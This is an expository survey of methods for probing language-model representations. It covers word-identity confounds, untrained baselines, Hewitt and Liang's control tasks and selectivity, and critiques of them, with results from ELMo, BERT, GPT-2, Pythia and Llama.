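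Kunz and Kuhlmann's informal analysis suggests that probes learn the easiest relations first, such as that between "the" and its noun. The embedding layer identifies words more clearly, so a probe can learn these cases from it sooner. The two studies are compatible, because Zhang and Bowman's smallest training set contained roughly 500 sentences, or over 10,000 tokens. But a probe's success with few examples can reflect easily memorised words as well as encoded grammar.

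Vector length also affects probing results when the training set is small. ELMo's embedding layer has 512 numbers and its first contextual layer has 1,024. At its normal length, the embedding layer did worse than the contextual layer at every training size. When Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled its length by repeating the same numbers, it beat the contextual layer with up to about 2,000 examples, although the repetition added no information. With all the data, repetition made almost no difference (72.7% against 72.9%), and the contextual layer was well ahead at 85.7%. Comparisons based on small training sets should therefore use vectors of equal length.

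### Reading the neighbours from a representation

To test their explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained a probe to predict the word a fixed number of positions away from a token, given that token's vector. In "I love NLP", for instance, a probe for the word two positions back receives the vector for "NLP" and should output "I". The possible answers were about 1,000 words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus.

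The untrained networks beat all the trained ones on this test, probably because training favours information that helps with the training task and gradually loses other details, whereas random weights mix in all words regardless of their usefulness. First layers were better for the immediate neighbours, and second layers tended to be better for words further away.

This result is good evidence that the trained networks encode more than the identities of neighbouring words. If tagging depended only on how well a probe could identify those words, the untrained networks should have been the best taggers, and they were not. However, the test left out words that occurred more than 1,000 times, including "the" and "to", which are among the most useful neighbours for telling a noun from a verb.

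Kunz and Kuhlmann ran a similar test on BERT and ELMo, using a small probe with 64 hidden units. The probe chose from all 8,282 word types in their data. The table gives the accuracy for each model's best layer, with ELMo's embedding layer for comparison.

| Word to identify | ELMo, embedding layer | ELMo, best layer | BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 85.0% | 85.0% | 84.8% |
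| Previous word | 11.3% | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Next word | 12.1% | 43.7% | 62.3% |
| Two words away | 7.6% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| Three words away | 5.6% | 12.8% | 14.7% |

The embedding layer contains nothing about the sentence, so its scores measure how often a probe can guess a neighbour from the word alone. The probe did much better on BERT's contextual layers, especially for the next word, where its score peaked at 62.3% at layer 3. That score probably understates how useful the information is for tagging. If the probe predicts "walked" when the neighbour is "walks", the prediction counts as wrong but still correctly indicates a verb form.

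BERT encodes nearby words most precisely in its early layers and words two positions away most precisely in its middle layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that this could explain the well-known finding that parts of speech are easiest to read from lower layers and sentence structure from middle ones. That order might arise because part-of-speech tags depend mostly on immediate neighbours, while relations within the sentence depend on more distant words. Researchers have often interpreted it instead as a sequence of grammatical processing steps.

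Position in the sentence also affects which words a probe can identify. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) used five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They checked that static vectors for the other words gave no clue to the target word. A probe then had to identify which of 30 candidate words was the subject, using the vector of one word in the sentence.

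The subject's identity remained readable from BERT's vectors throughout the sentence. In GPT, which processes text from left to right, it was readable from the subject onwards, and most readable at the second "the", two words later. In ELMo, it was much less readable at the determiners and the object. Results for the identities of the verb and the object were similar. All of these scores were far above chance but well below 100%.

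Klafka and Ettinger also trained probes to predict features of a neighbouring word, such as whether the subject was singular or plural, and often got nearly perfect accuracy. They concluded that the models encode such features more strongly than the neighbouring word's identity. The comparison is uneven, because choosing between two values is easier than choosing among 30 words. Still, the result suggests another way for a probe to tag "walk" correctly. The representation might encode the word "walk" and the fact that a determiner precedes it, and the probe might learn from the treebank that this combination means "noun".

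### What an untrained network can rule out

Kunz and Kuhlmann use the term "context-only hypothesis" for the claim that a probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that comparing a trained network with an untrained one cannot refute this hypothesis. The trained network might do better because it encodes grammar, or because it compresses the surrounding words into a form easier for the probe to use. The same objection applies to a common variant of the untrained baseline, ELMo with random weights in its contextual layers.

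Zhang and Bowman's neighbouring-word test partly addresses this objection, since the trained networks tagged better despite preserving less about exact neighbours. The test does not rule out that they preserve the neighbours' usual categories. An untrained network is therefore most useful for showing how much of a score requires no learning by the model, but it does not explain the rest of the score.

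Later work used transformers. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) compared trained and untrained versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 17 sets of probing data. They then removed the test items that a probe could solve by memorising exact single words, phrases or word pairs. On one English treebank, the linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy fell from about 94% to 79.7% for trained BERT, and from about 63% to 25.9% for untrained BERT. On the dependency labels that remained after the removal, the probe scored 69.4% for trained BERT and 32.6% for untrained BERT.

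So the untrained network's score depended much more on memorisation. But removing these items also favours the trained network because it can still use word-level categories when memorised labels don't help. When the task was only to predict whether two words were linked, the linear probe scored 66.5% with trained BERT and 62.7% with untrained BERT, so removing memorisable items did not always produce a clear difference.

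The problem also affects newer methods. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, features from randomly initialised Pythia models got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models.

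*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that comparison with randomised networks should be a standard statistical test. When applied to probing, its version of the test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the reported effect sizes. It also recommends more specific comparisons, such as randomising only one block of the network or using a partly trained model. Researchers also use partly trained models to study when a model acquires syntax.

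### Dating the acquisition of syntax

Wang and colleagues probed Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters at 19 checkpoints (copies saved during training), from step 1 to step 143,000. They used twelve tasks covering statistics of words and short sequences, grammar (parts of speech and three properties of dependencies), and meaning (names and classes of nouns and verbs).

For each task, they also trained a probe on random labels and subtracted its score from the real probe's score, a difference called selectivity. In the tasks on grammar and meaning, they tied each random label to a single word type. In the tasks on sequence statistics, such as how probable a word is after the two words before it, they tied the random values to pairs or triples of subwords.

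The pairs and triples do not measure how well a probe can memorise neighbouring words, because none of the test sequences occurred in the probe's training data. The random-label probes did worse than always guessing the average, so selectivity came out higher than the real probe's score. For parts of speech and dependencies, the random labels control for memorisation of single words but not of word sequences.

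A separate experiment on subject–verb agreement shows how much a neighbouring word can matter. The probe received the 410-million-parameter model's representation of the last token before a verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. In "The dogs near the house", for example, it would receive the vector for "house" and should predict a plural verb. The training and test data had no sentence beginnings in common.

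| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guess the more common answer, plural | 66.9% |
| Look up the usual answer for the last token | 84.7% |
| Probe, after about 1,000 training steps | about 93% |

The probe made 79% fewer errors than always guessing "plural" and 54% fewer than the lookup. The lookup probably does so well because researchers chose sentences in which at least one noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number. When that noun is the last one before the verb, as "house" is, a singular noun signals a plural verb. A probe could learn this reversed rule and then fail on ordinary sentences such as "The dog barks".

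The choice of baseline and milestone therefore affects when the model seems to acquire agreement. Selectivity rose fastest around step 297, but the probe's accuracy took roughly 1,000 steps to reach 93%, clearly above the lookup. Wang and colleagues also tested the model without a probe, by checking whether it gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability. Accuracy on that test rose fastest around step 1,414.

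The early rise might show that the model had begun to represent the subject's number, or that it had begun to group nouns into singular and plural, which would make the reversed rule easier for a linear probe to learn. Random labels cannot distinguish these explanations, because grouping nouns by number does not help a probe memorise arbitrary labels. The later score of 93% is stronger evidence that the model represents the subject's number, since the last token alone does not account for it, though a probe could still be using other words near the verb.

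Subtracting the random-label score does little to correct the dates. That score barely changed during training in the twelve main tasks, so for many of them the selectivity curve had almost the same shape as the real probe's score curve, and its fastest rise came at roughly the same point. For two properties of dependencies, the length of the link and the word's depth in the sentence structure, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint but still rose steadily. Probes learned random labels tied to words more easily than these properties, which depend more on the sentence.

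Wang and colleagues also looked for a sign of learning other than the probe's accuracy. For each task, they measured how strongly the model's prediction error responded to small changes along the directions that the probe used. If these *k* directions account for a share π of the total response in a representation of *d* numbers, then:

engagement = log₂(π / (*k*/*d*))

The part-of-speech probe uses 15 of 1,024 dimensions, and 15 random directions would account for about 1.5% of the response on average. A share of 3%, twice that, would give an engagement of about one bit. Concept Energy is the part-of-speech probe's engagement minus that of the random-label probe.

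Concept Energy reached its first clear peak before selectivity rose fastest in 11 of 12 tasks for the smaller model and 9 of 12 for the larger one. This suggests that the training objective was already acting on these directions before the labels became much easier to read. But the order depends on which Concept Energy milestone is used. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, that point came first in only 4 of 12 tasks for each model. They also caution that the measure does not show whether a model uses a concept.

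## Control tasks: giving each word a random label

A control task keeps the model's representations as the probe's input and changes the labels, whereas word-only baselines and untrained networks change the input. Hewitt and Liang proposed giving each word type a random label and training the probe to predict these labels. A probe can do well only by memorising them, so its accuracy indicates how much it could memorise when trained on real tags.

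### How to build one

For parts of speech, the procedure has five steps:

1. List every word type in the training and test sentences.
2. Draw one label at random for each type, using the real tags' shares of the corpus as probabilities. If 15% of tokens are singular nouns, each type has a 15% chance of getting that label.
3. Replace the tag of every token, in both training and test sentences, with the label of its type.
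4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same representations to predict these labels, and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.
5. Subtract this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real tags.

The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows one possible draw for two short sentences.

| Token | Real tag | Control label |
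|---|---|---|
| Anna | proper noun | verb |
| gave | verb | noun |
| the | determiner | noun |
| dog | noun | preposition |
| a | determiner | pronoun |
| walk (in "Anna gave the dog a walk") | noun | determiner |
| They | pronoun | noun |
| walk (in "They walk home") | verb | determiner |
| home | adverb | verb |

The real tag of "walk" differs between the sentences, but its control label stays the same. Nothing about the meaning, spelling or usual contexts of "dog" suggests its control label, "preposition". To label "dog" correctly in a new sentence, the probe has to identify the word from its vector and apply the label that word had in training.

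Hewitt and Liang set two requirements for a control task, structure and randomness. Structure means that a token's label depends only on its word type. If every token had its own random label, the labels in the training sentences would provide no information about those in the test sentences, and no probe could do better than chance. Randomness means that each type's label is independent of all the others. If every animal had the same label, a probe could use the word's category to work out the label for "cat" from those for "dog" and "horse", instead of memorizing it.

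The exact probabilities in step 2 matter less. Hewitt and Liang used the real tags' shares so that each label would be about as common in the control task as in the real one. The match is only approximate because a few words are so frequent. If "the" is assigned the interjection label, that normally rare label will cover several per cent of the text.

### A version for dependencies

Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for predicting which word each word depends on. The correct answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences differ in length, so a word type can't have a fixed answer such as "position 9". They therefore randomly assigned each type one of three rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

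| Word | Really depends on | Rule drawn | Control answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | gave | last word | walk |
| gave | none (not scored) | itself | gave |
| the | dog | first word | Anna |
| dog | gave | itself | dog |
| a | walk | last word | walk |
| walk | gave | first word | Anna |

In "They walk home", the same rule would attach "walk" to "They". The probe therefore has to identify the word, retrieve its rule and find the right position. The answers don't form a valid sentence structure, but this doesn't matter because each prediction is scored separately in both tasks.

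### The highest possible control score

A table that stored the control label of every training word would be right on every familiar word in the test sentences, because a word's label never varies. On unseen words it could only guess. If *u* is the share of test tokens whose type is absent from the training sentences, and *m* is the share of the most common label, the ceiling is:

ceiling = (1 − *u*) + *u* × *m*

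If 5% of test tokens are unseen and the most common label covers 15% of tokens, the ceiling is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 95.75%. In the Wall Street Journal split that Manning used, 2.8% of test tokens are unseen, so the ceiling would be about 97.6% if the most common label again covered 15%.

The ceiling applies only to the control task. On real tags a probe can score higher, because spelling, word-level category and the rest of the sentence help it predict the tags of unseen words. But real tags vary between uses of the same word, which makes them harder to predict with a lookup table. In the earlier 100-token text, a lookup table scores 92% on the real tags and would score 100% on control labels.

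If the training and test sentences share no words, *u* is 1 and the ceiling falls to the accuracy of guessing. For this reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the characters in words, used no control tasks. None of the words in its probes' training data appeared in the test data, so memorised answers could not have helped.

### Results for ELMo

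Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on ELMo's first contextual layer. They trained probes on 39,832 Penn Treebank sentences, using a set of 45 tags, and measured accuracy on the treebank's development set, which researchers set aside for comparing designs. The multi-layer probes had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

For dependencies, the simplest probe was bilinear. It scores each possible pairing of a word *i* with a word *j* by multiplying their vectors through a single matrix *A*, and picks the *j* with the highest score:

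score(*j*) = *h*ⱼ · *A* *h*ᵢ

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

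On parts of speech, adding a hidden layer to the probe improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random labels. The larger gain on random labels is probably due to the probe's added capacity. ELMo's vectors at this layer each have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe needs about 46,000 weights for 45 tags, while the probe with one hidden layer needs about 1.07 million. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on real tags may also come from the larger probe itself rather than from additional information in ELMo's vectors.

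Even the linear probe could recall an arbitrary label for 71% of tokens. On the real task, it could also use whatever ELMo encodes about categories, so it didn't necessarily rely on memory for 71% of its answers.

Selectivity was much lower for dependencies than for tagging, and slightly negative for one probe. But the two tasks are not directly comparable, because the dependency control task has only three rules to remember instead of 45 labels, and the real dependency task is harder than tagging.

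### Making probes more selective

Hewitt and Liang then tried several ways of limiting what a probe can learn. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked best for parts of speech. This left the probe with one hidden layer about 1% as many weights. Its accuracy on real tags fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. They concluded that the probes in common use, with hundreds of hidden units or more, were far larger than the task required.

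Training on less data also raised selectivity for parts of speech, since memorising takes many examples. But it considerably reduced accuracy on the real dependency task.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, also worked, especially for dependencies. But it did so only at some strengths, and there was no obvious way to know the right one in advance. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech, although it made the multi-layer dependency probes more selective.

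Dropout, the most popular method at the time, sets a random share of the numbers to zero at each training step. It did not reliably make multi-layer probes more selective. The next table gives accuracy on the real task, followed by selectivity. The dropout rate is 40%, and the last column shows the settings Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for both high accuracy and high selectivity.

| Task | Probe | Default | With dropout | Hand-picked settings |
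|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 33.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 16.6 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 15.4 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 7.9 |
| Dependencies | One hidden layer | 92.3 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 6.2 |
| Dependencies | Two hidden layers | 93.9 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 3.0 |

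The bilinear probe is an exception. Hewitt and Liang write that their chosen settings beat dropout in every case, but dropout gave this probe more than twice the selectivity of weight decay, at a cost of 0.6 points of accuracy. (Their text also gives 16.7 as the bilinear probe's default selectivity, where their table has 6.6.)

Multi-layer probes remained more accurate on dependencies under most settings. Hewitt and Liang take this to mean that ELMo encodes some information about sentence structure in a form that a bilinear probe cannot extract. They consider a multi-layer probe reasonable for such tasks if researchers tune it for selectivity.

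They also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten probes with one hidden layer. The larger probes were better at telling whether a word before a noun was an adjective or a noun itself, as with "rental" in "rental equipment", which the treebank tags as an adjective. But they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the treebank tags it as singular. Hewitt and Liang guess that the larger probe detects "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combines them itself. If so, the resulting tag reflects a category that the probe constructed and that ELMo may not represent.

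### Comparing layers

Hewitt and Liang also used control tasks to re-examine the finding that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. They added an untrained variant, in which a network with random weights mixes the vectors from ELMo's trained embedding layer. Control accuracy is real accuracy minus selectivity.

| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: real | One hidden layer: selectivity |
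|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained variant | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1, and hardly more accurate than on the untrained variant. The larger probe is slightly less accurate on layer 2 than on the untrained variant. But the linear probe's selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2 than on layer 1, and 10.8 points higher than on the untrained variant.

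These results led Hewitt and Liang to suggest that word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo encodes about the category. The lower control accuracy is consistent with word identity being harder to read from that layer, but it does not show how much the probes used word identity to predict the real tags. Conditional probing later attributed at least half of the gap between the two layers to word identity.

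Control accuracy depends on more than the probe. The linear probe had the same design in all three rows, but its control accuracy varied by more than 10 points. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later raised this as an objection to the method.

For dependencies the comparison is less clear.

| Representation | Bilinear: real | Bilinear: selectivity | One hidden layer: real | One hidden layer: selectivity |
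|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained variant | 79.9 | −4.3 | 86.5 | −9.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 89.7 | 6.7 | 92.5 | −1.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 84.5 | 6.2 | 89.5 | 1.4 |

The figures for layer 1 differ slightly from those in Hewitt and Liang's main experiment. Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective for every probe and both tasks, but the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on layer 1, and 5.2 points more accurate there. Both trained layers clearly beat the untrained variant on accuracy and selectivity, so the evidence for learned information is stronger here than for parts of speech.

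### Control tasks in newer models

Li and Subramani used control tasks on 25 models, including several with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. The table shows the linear probe's results for English in Llama-3-8B, with control accuracy again calculated by subtraction.

| Depth in the network | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
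|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 91.2 | 87.1 | 4.1 |
| 25% | 97.1 | 45.5 | 51.6 |
| 50% | 97.4 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| 75% | 97.6 | 50.2 | 47.4 |
| Last layer | 96.2 | 46.5 | 49.7 |

Selectivity rises by 47.5 points over the first quarter of the network. Only 5.9 of those points come from better predictions of the real labels, and the other 41.6 come from worse predictions of the random ones. Selectivity therefore rises mostly because individual words become harder to recognise. The probe already predicts inflection with 91% accuracy at the embedding layer, so a chart of selectivity alone would wrongly suggest that the model computes most of a word's inflection in these later layers.

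At the embedding layer, selectivity was 34.8 for BERT-Base and 4.1 for Llama, although their accuracies on the real labels were only about two points apart. Llama's vectors have more than five times as many dimensions, which gives a linear probe more weights for memorising the random labels. Differences in selectivity between models can therefore partly reflect the number of dimensions in their vectors.

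Li and Subramani also confirmed that linear probes are usually more selective than multi-layer ones, even though their multi-layer probes had only 64 hidden units. The main exception was Turkish, where the multi-layer probe was more selective for several models.

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for MasakhaPOS, a collection of African-language texts with part-of-speech tags. They tested seven models on six languages, using a probe with one hidden layer of 50 units. The table gives the range across models at each model's best layer.

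| Language | Lowest selectivity | Highest selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | −0.8 | 7.6 |
| Swahili | 16.4 | 23.6 |
| Hausa | 9.8 | 26.6 |
| Naija (Nigerian Pidgin) | 14.6 | 27.3 |
| Luganda | 18.9 | 28.0 |
| isiXhosa | 30.9 | 43.1 |

Aduah and Meyer link the low scores for Igbo to the small amount of text from related languages in the models' training data. The ceiling on control accuracy may also contribute to the differences between languages. isiXhosa builds long words from many parts, so a test text is likely to contain many forms that are absent from the probe's training data. If a quarter of the test tokens were unseen and the most common label had a share of 25%, control accuracy could not exceed about 81%. A probe with 90% accuracy on the real tags would then have a selectivity of at least 9 percentage points, even if it had memorised the label of every familiar word. Reporting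 control accuracy and the share of unseen words for each language would show how much the ceiling affects the scores.

Comparisons within a language avoid this problem. AfroXLMR-large is the multilingual model XLM-R-large trained further on African languages, and its selectivity was 2 to 7 points higher than XLM-R-large's in all six languages. The largest gain was in Luganda, which that further training did not include, so training on related languages may have helped.

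In most of the models, selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and dipped slightly at the end. Aduah and Meyer interpret this as the usual concentration of syntax in the middle and later layers. Llama's figures suggest another possible cause, since selectivity also rises when words become harder to recognise.

The researchers did not build a control task for named entities, because a name can span several words and it isn't obvious how to assign random labels to such spans. Instead, they compared each model with a randomly initialised copy.

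Bondielli and colleagues trained a part-of-speech probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. The probe scored 88% on real tags and 54% on random labels, and they concluded that word identity plays only a minor role. The gap shows that the probe did more than memorise arbitrary labels. But their embedding-layer probe did equally well on the real tags, so the extra accuracy could come entirely from each word's usual part of speech.

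Researchers have also adapted control tasks to shortcuts other than the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on internal states from two language models' written reasoning to predict whether transplanting a given state (patching) would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising a state's position.

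The study used two controls. One gave all states at the same position a single random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for all tokens of a word type. The other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any link between a label and its individual state. Selectivity against this second control was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis, with an average AUROC difference of about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

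The second control would also work for parts of speech. Researchers would shuffle the real tags among the occurrences of each word, so that "walk" remained a noun 60% of the time but in random sentences. On familiar words, a probe could then do no better than give each one its most common tag, as the majority-tag baseline does. If a probe had enough capacity and data to reach that level, its selectivity on those words would equal its gain over the baseline.

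## What selectivity does and does not show

Researchers often treat high selectivity as evidence that a language model represents grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. The reasoning behind this has four steps:

1. The control labels are random, so they cannot be in the representation.
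2. Control accuracy therefore measures only how well the probe can memorise.
3. Memorising accounts for a similar share of the probe's accuracy on the real tags.
4. Subtracting control accuracy from real accuracy therefore leaves what the representation encodes.

The first step is nearly right. The other three fail in ways that affect published results.

### Whether random labels can be in the representation

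Researchers draw the control labels after the model is trained, so the model cannot have learned them. But the representation usually reveals the word, and anyone with the list of labels can then look up the word's label.

This causes trouble for the main theoretical defence of selectivity. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, start by splitting a probe's cross-entropy into parts:

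cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + excess

As before, I(T;R) is the mutual information between tag and representation, and the excess comes from the probe's imperfect probabilities. They argue that a low cross-entropy can come from a representation rich in information or from a probe that has learned the task well, which Pimentel and colleagues had called a false dichotomy. The formula supports Pimentel and colleagues. Cross-entropy is the sum of H(T) − I(T;R) and the excess, and neither can be negative, so it is low only when both are low. A good score therefore requires information in the representation. It is harder to tell what kind of information that is, because the word's identity alone supplies most of what a tagger needs.

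Zhu and Rudzicz compare selectivity, measured in cross-entropy, with Pimentel and colleagues' gain over a word-only input. Both equal I(T;R), plus the excess in the control condition, minus the excess on the real task, plus a constant. They conclude that the two criteria differ only by irrelevant terms. That conclusion depends on the control labels being independent of the representation, in which case no probe could do better than guessing. But probes on ELMo's first contextual layer got 71% to 93% of the control labels right.

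Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment also gives little support to the claim that the criteria are almost equivalent. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, so the choice of criterion largely determines which probe looks best. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. Belinkov repeats the claim.

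### Control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe

If a probe with perfect memory can identify 90% of words from one layer and 60% from another, its control accuracy will be about 90% on the first and 60% on the second, although its ability to memorise is the same for both.

*Probing via Prompting* provides experimental evidence against the second step. Using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it compares two ordinary probes with a prompting method that has no separate classifier. In the prompting method, the model reads a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, then predicts a special symbol that stands for the tag. Training changes only a prefix of 200 artificial subword vectors placed before the text. The study also tests all three methods on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

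| Model | Method | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Multi-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2 | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random GPT-2 | Multi-layer probe | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random GPT-2 | Linear probe | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

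Prompting had the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2, which suggests that it memorises the most. But on random GPT-2 it barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns the least on its own. The researchers resolved this contradiction by rejecting the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. If it did, control accuracy would have stayed the same on the random network, but it fell for all three methods.

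The fall from 74.48% to 7.66% is the largest, but the two ordinary probes give better evidence. Prompting works through the model's own layers, so random weights disable the method itself as well as changing the representations. With the ordinary probes, control accuracy fell by 24 and 13 points. Random weights don't always lower control accuracy, though. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the linear probe memorised labels more easily from an untrained variant of ELMo than from either trained layer.

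Hewitt and Liang recognized that a probe's performance depends partly on the representation. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill. But they also wrote that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself", and later studies have mostly followed this simpler claim.

Selectivity is more reliable for comparing probes on the same layer, because they all work from the same representations. Between layers or models, a change in selectivity can come from real accuracy or control accuracy, so researchers need to report both. If control accuracy drops because words have become harder to identify, but real accuracy stays high, as in the first quarter of Llama-3-8B, the probe is probably relying less on recognising individual words.

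### Being able to memorise is not the same as memorising

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe on ELMo got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the control labels right. These figures add up to 168.4%, so the probe must have been right in both tasks for at least 68.4% of tokens. It was right only in the real task for between 26.0% and 28.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies (26.0 points), is therefore the minimum share of tokens for which the probe found the real tag but could not recall an arbitrary one. For the tokens it got right in both tasks, the scores do not show how the probe found the real tag.

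It may have relied on word-level category, which requires far less memorising than a separate random label for every word.

A probe can also have high selectivity despite memorising some labels. Suppose a text contains 1,000 equally common words, and a model groups 950 of them correctly by category. A small probe can memorise only 50 labels, so it memorises those of the 50 words the model grouped wrongly and scores 100%. On the control task, it can recall 50 labels and has to guess the rest. If the most common label covers 15% of words, the probe scores about 19%, so its selectivity is 81 points.

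Li and Subramani rely on the third step when they compare linear and multi-layer probes. They subtract the linear probe's selectivity from the multi-layer probe's, and take a negative result to mean that the larger probe's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. For English inflection halfway through Llama-3-8B, the result is −6.8 points. With the larger probe, real accuracy rose from 97.4% to 97.7% and control accuracy from 49.2% to 56.3%. These figures show that the larger probe was better at memorising random labels when trained on them, but not that it memorised more of the real ones.

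### High selectivity without any context

The fourth step treats whatever remains after the subtraction as a property of the representation. Even where that is true, the property may be each word's usual category, which is the same in every sentence. Suppose there are two representations of the earlier 100-token text. One records only each word's usual category, so "dog" and "walk" have the same vector. The other identifies every word and also marks whether "walk" is a noun or a verb in its sentence. The table assumes that the four words have four different control labels and that the probe makes the best possible use of each representation.

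| What the representation contains | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual category only | 92 | 80 | 12 |
| Word identity and category in context | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With the first representation, the probe cannot distinguish "dog" from "walk", so it always gets the control label of one of them wrong, which lowers its score on the control task by 20 points. The second representation contains far more grammatical information, but the probe can identify every word from it, so selectivity is zero.

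Real models show the same effect. In Li and Subramani's Russian data, a linear probe on the embedding layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted inflection with 85.0% accuracy and a selectivity of 51.8 points. This selectivity is higher than the 48.2 points for English halfway through Llama-3-8B, even though an embedding layer contains no information about the sentence. This is probably because the researchers represented each word by the vector of its last subword. The end of a Russian word often shows its number or tense without showing which word it is. A probe on the same layer identified the word's dictionary form only 31.5% of the time.

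### Pimentel and colleagues' objections

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controls but object to this one. Their first objection is that each word keeps the same control label wherever it appears. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task would give it only one label, and they argue that this makes the task look little like natural language. A defender can answer that a task designed to measure memorising must be solvable by memorising. However, control accuracy then provides no information about how a probe handles ambiguous words. Shuffling the real tags among the occurrences of each word would preserve the ambiguity.

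They also ask why researchers should penalise memorising at all, when learning individual words is part of knowing a language. The answer depends on whether the probe or the model has done the memorising. Researchers use selectivity to discount what the probe has memorised, but it can also penalise what the model has learned about words. A model that keeps its words clearly distinct makes random labels easier for the probe to learn, which lowers selectivity.

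The two sides also disagree about the mistakes of larger probes, such as the wrong plural tags in company names that Hewitt and Liang blamed on the probe itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that a more accurate probe is, overall, less likely to misrepresent what the model encodes, so researchers should use the best one available. But the larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate, which is weak support for this reply. Accuracy also measures agreement with the treebank, which a probe can improve by learning distinctions that the model does not make. However, Hewitt and Liang did not test their explanation of the errors.

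Hewitt and Liang later proposed conditional probing with two colleagues. They present it as a direct solution to the problem with the second step when researchers compare layers, and it needs no random labels. Control tasks are still useful for showing how much a given probe could memorise. But Belinkov points out that they suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence.

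### Charging the probe for what it has to learn

Another approach is to make memorising count against the score on the real task, so no subtraction is needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as data compression. Alice has the representations of all the tokens and their tags, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. The message is short if the tags are easy to predict from the representations, but Bob also needs the probe that makes the predictions, which adds to the number of bits.

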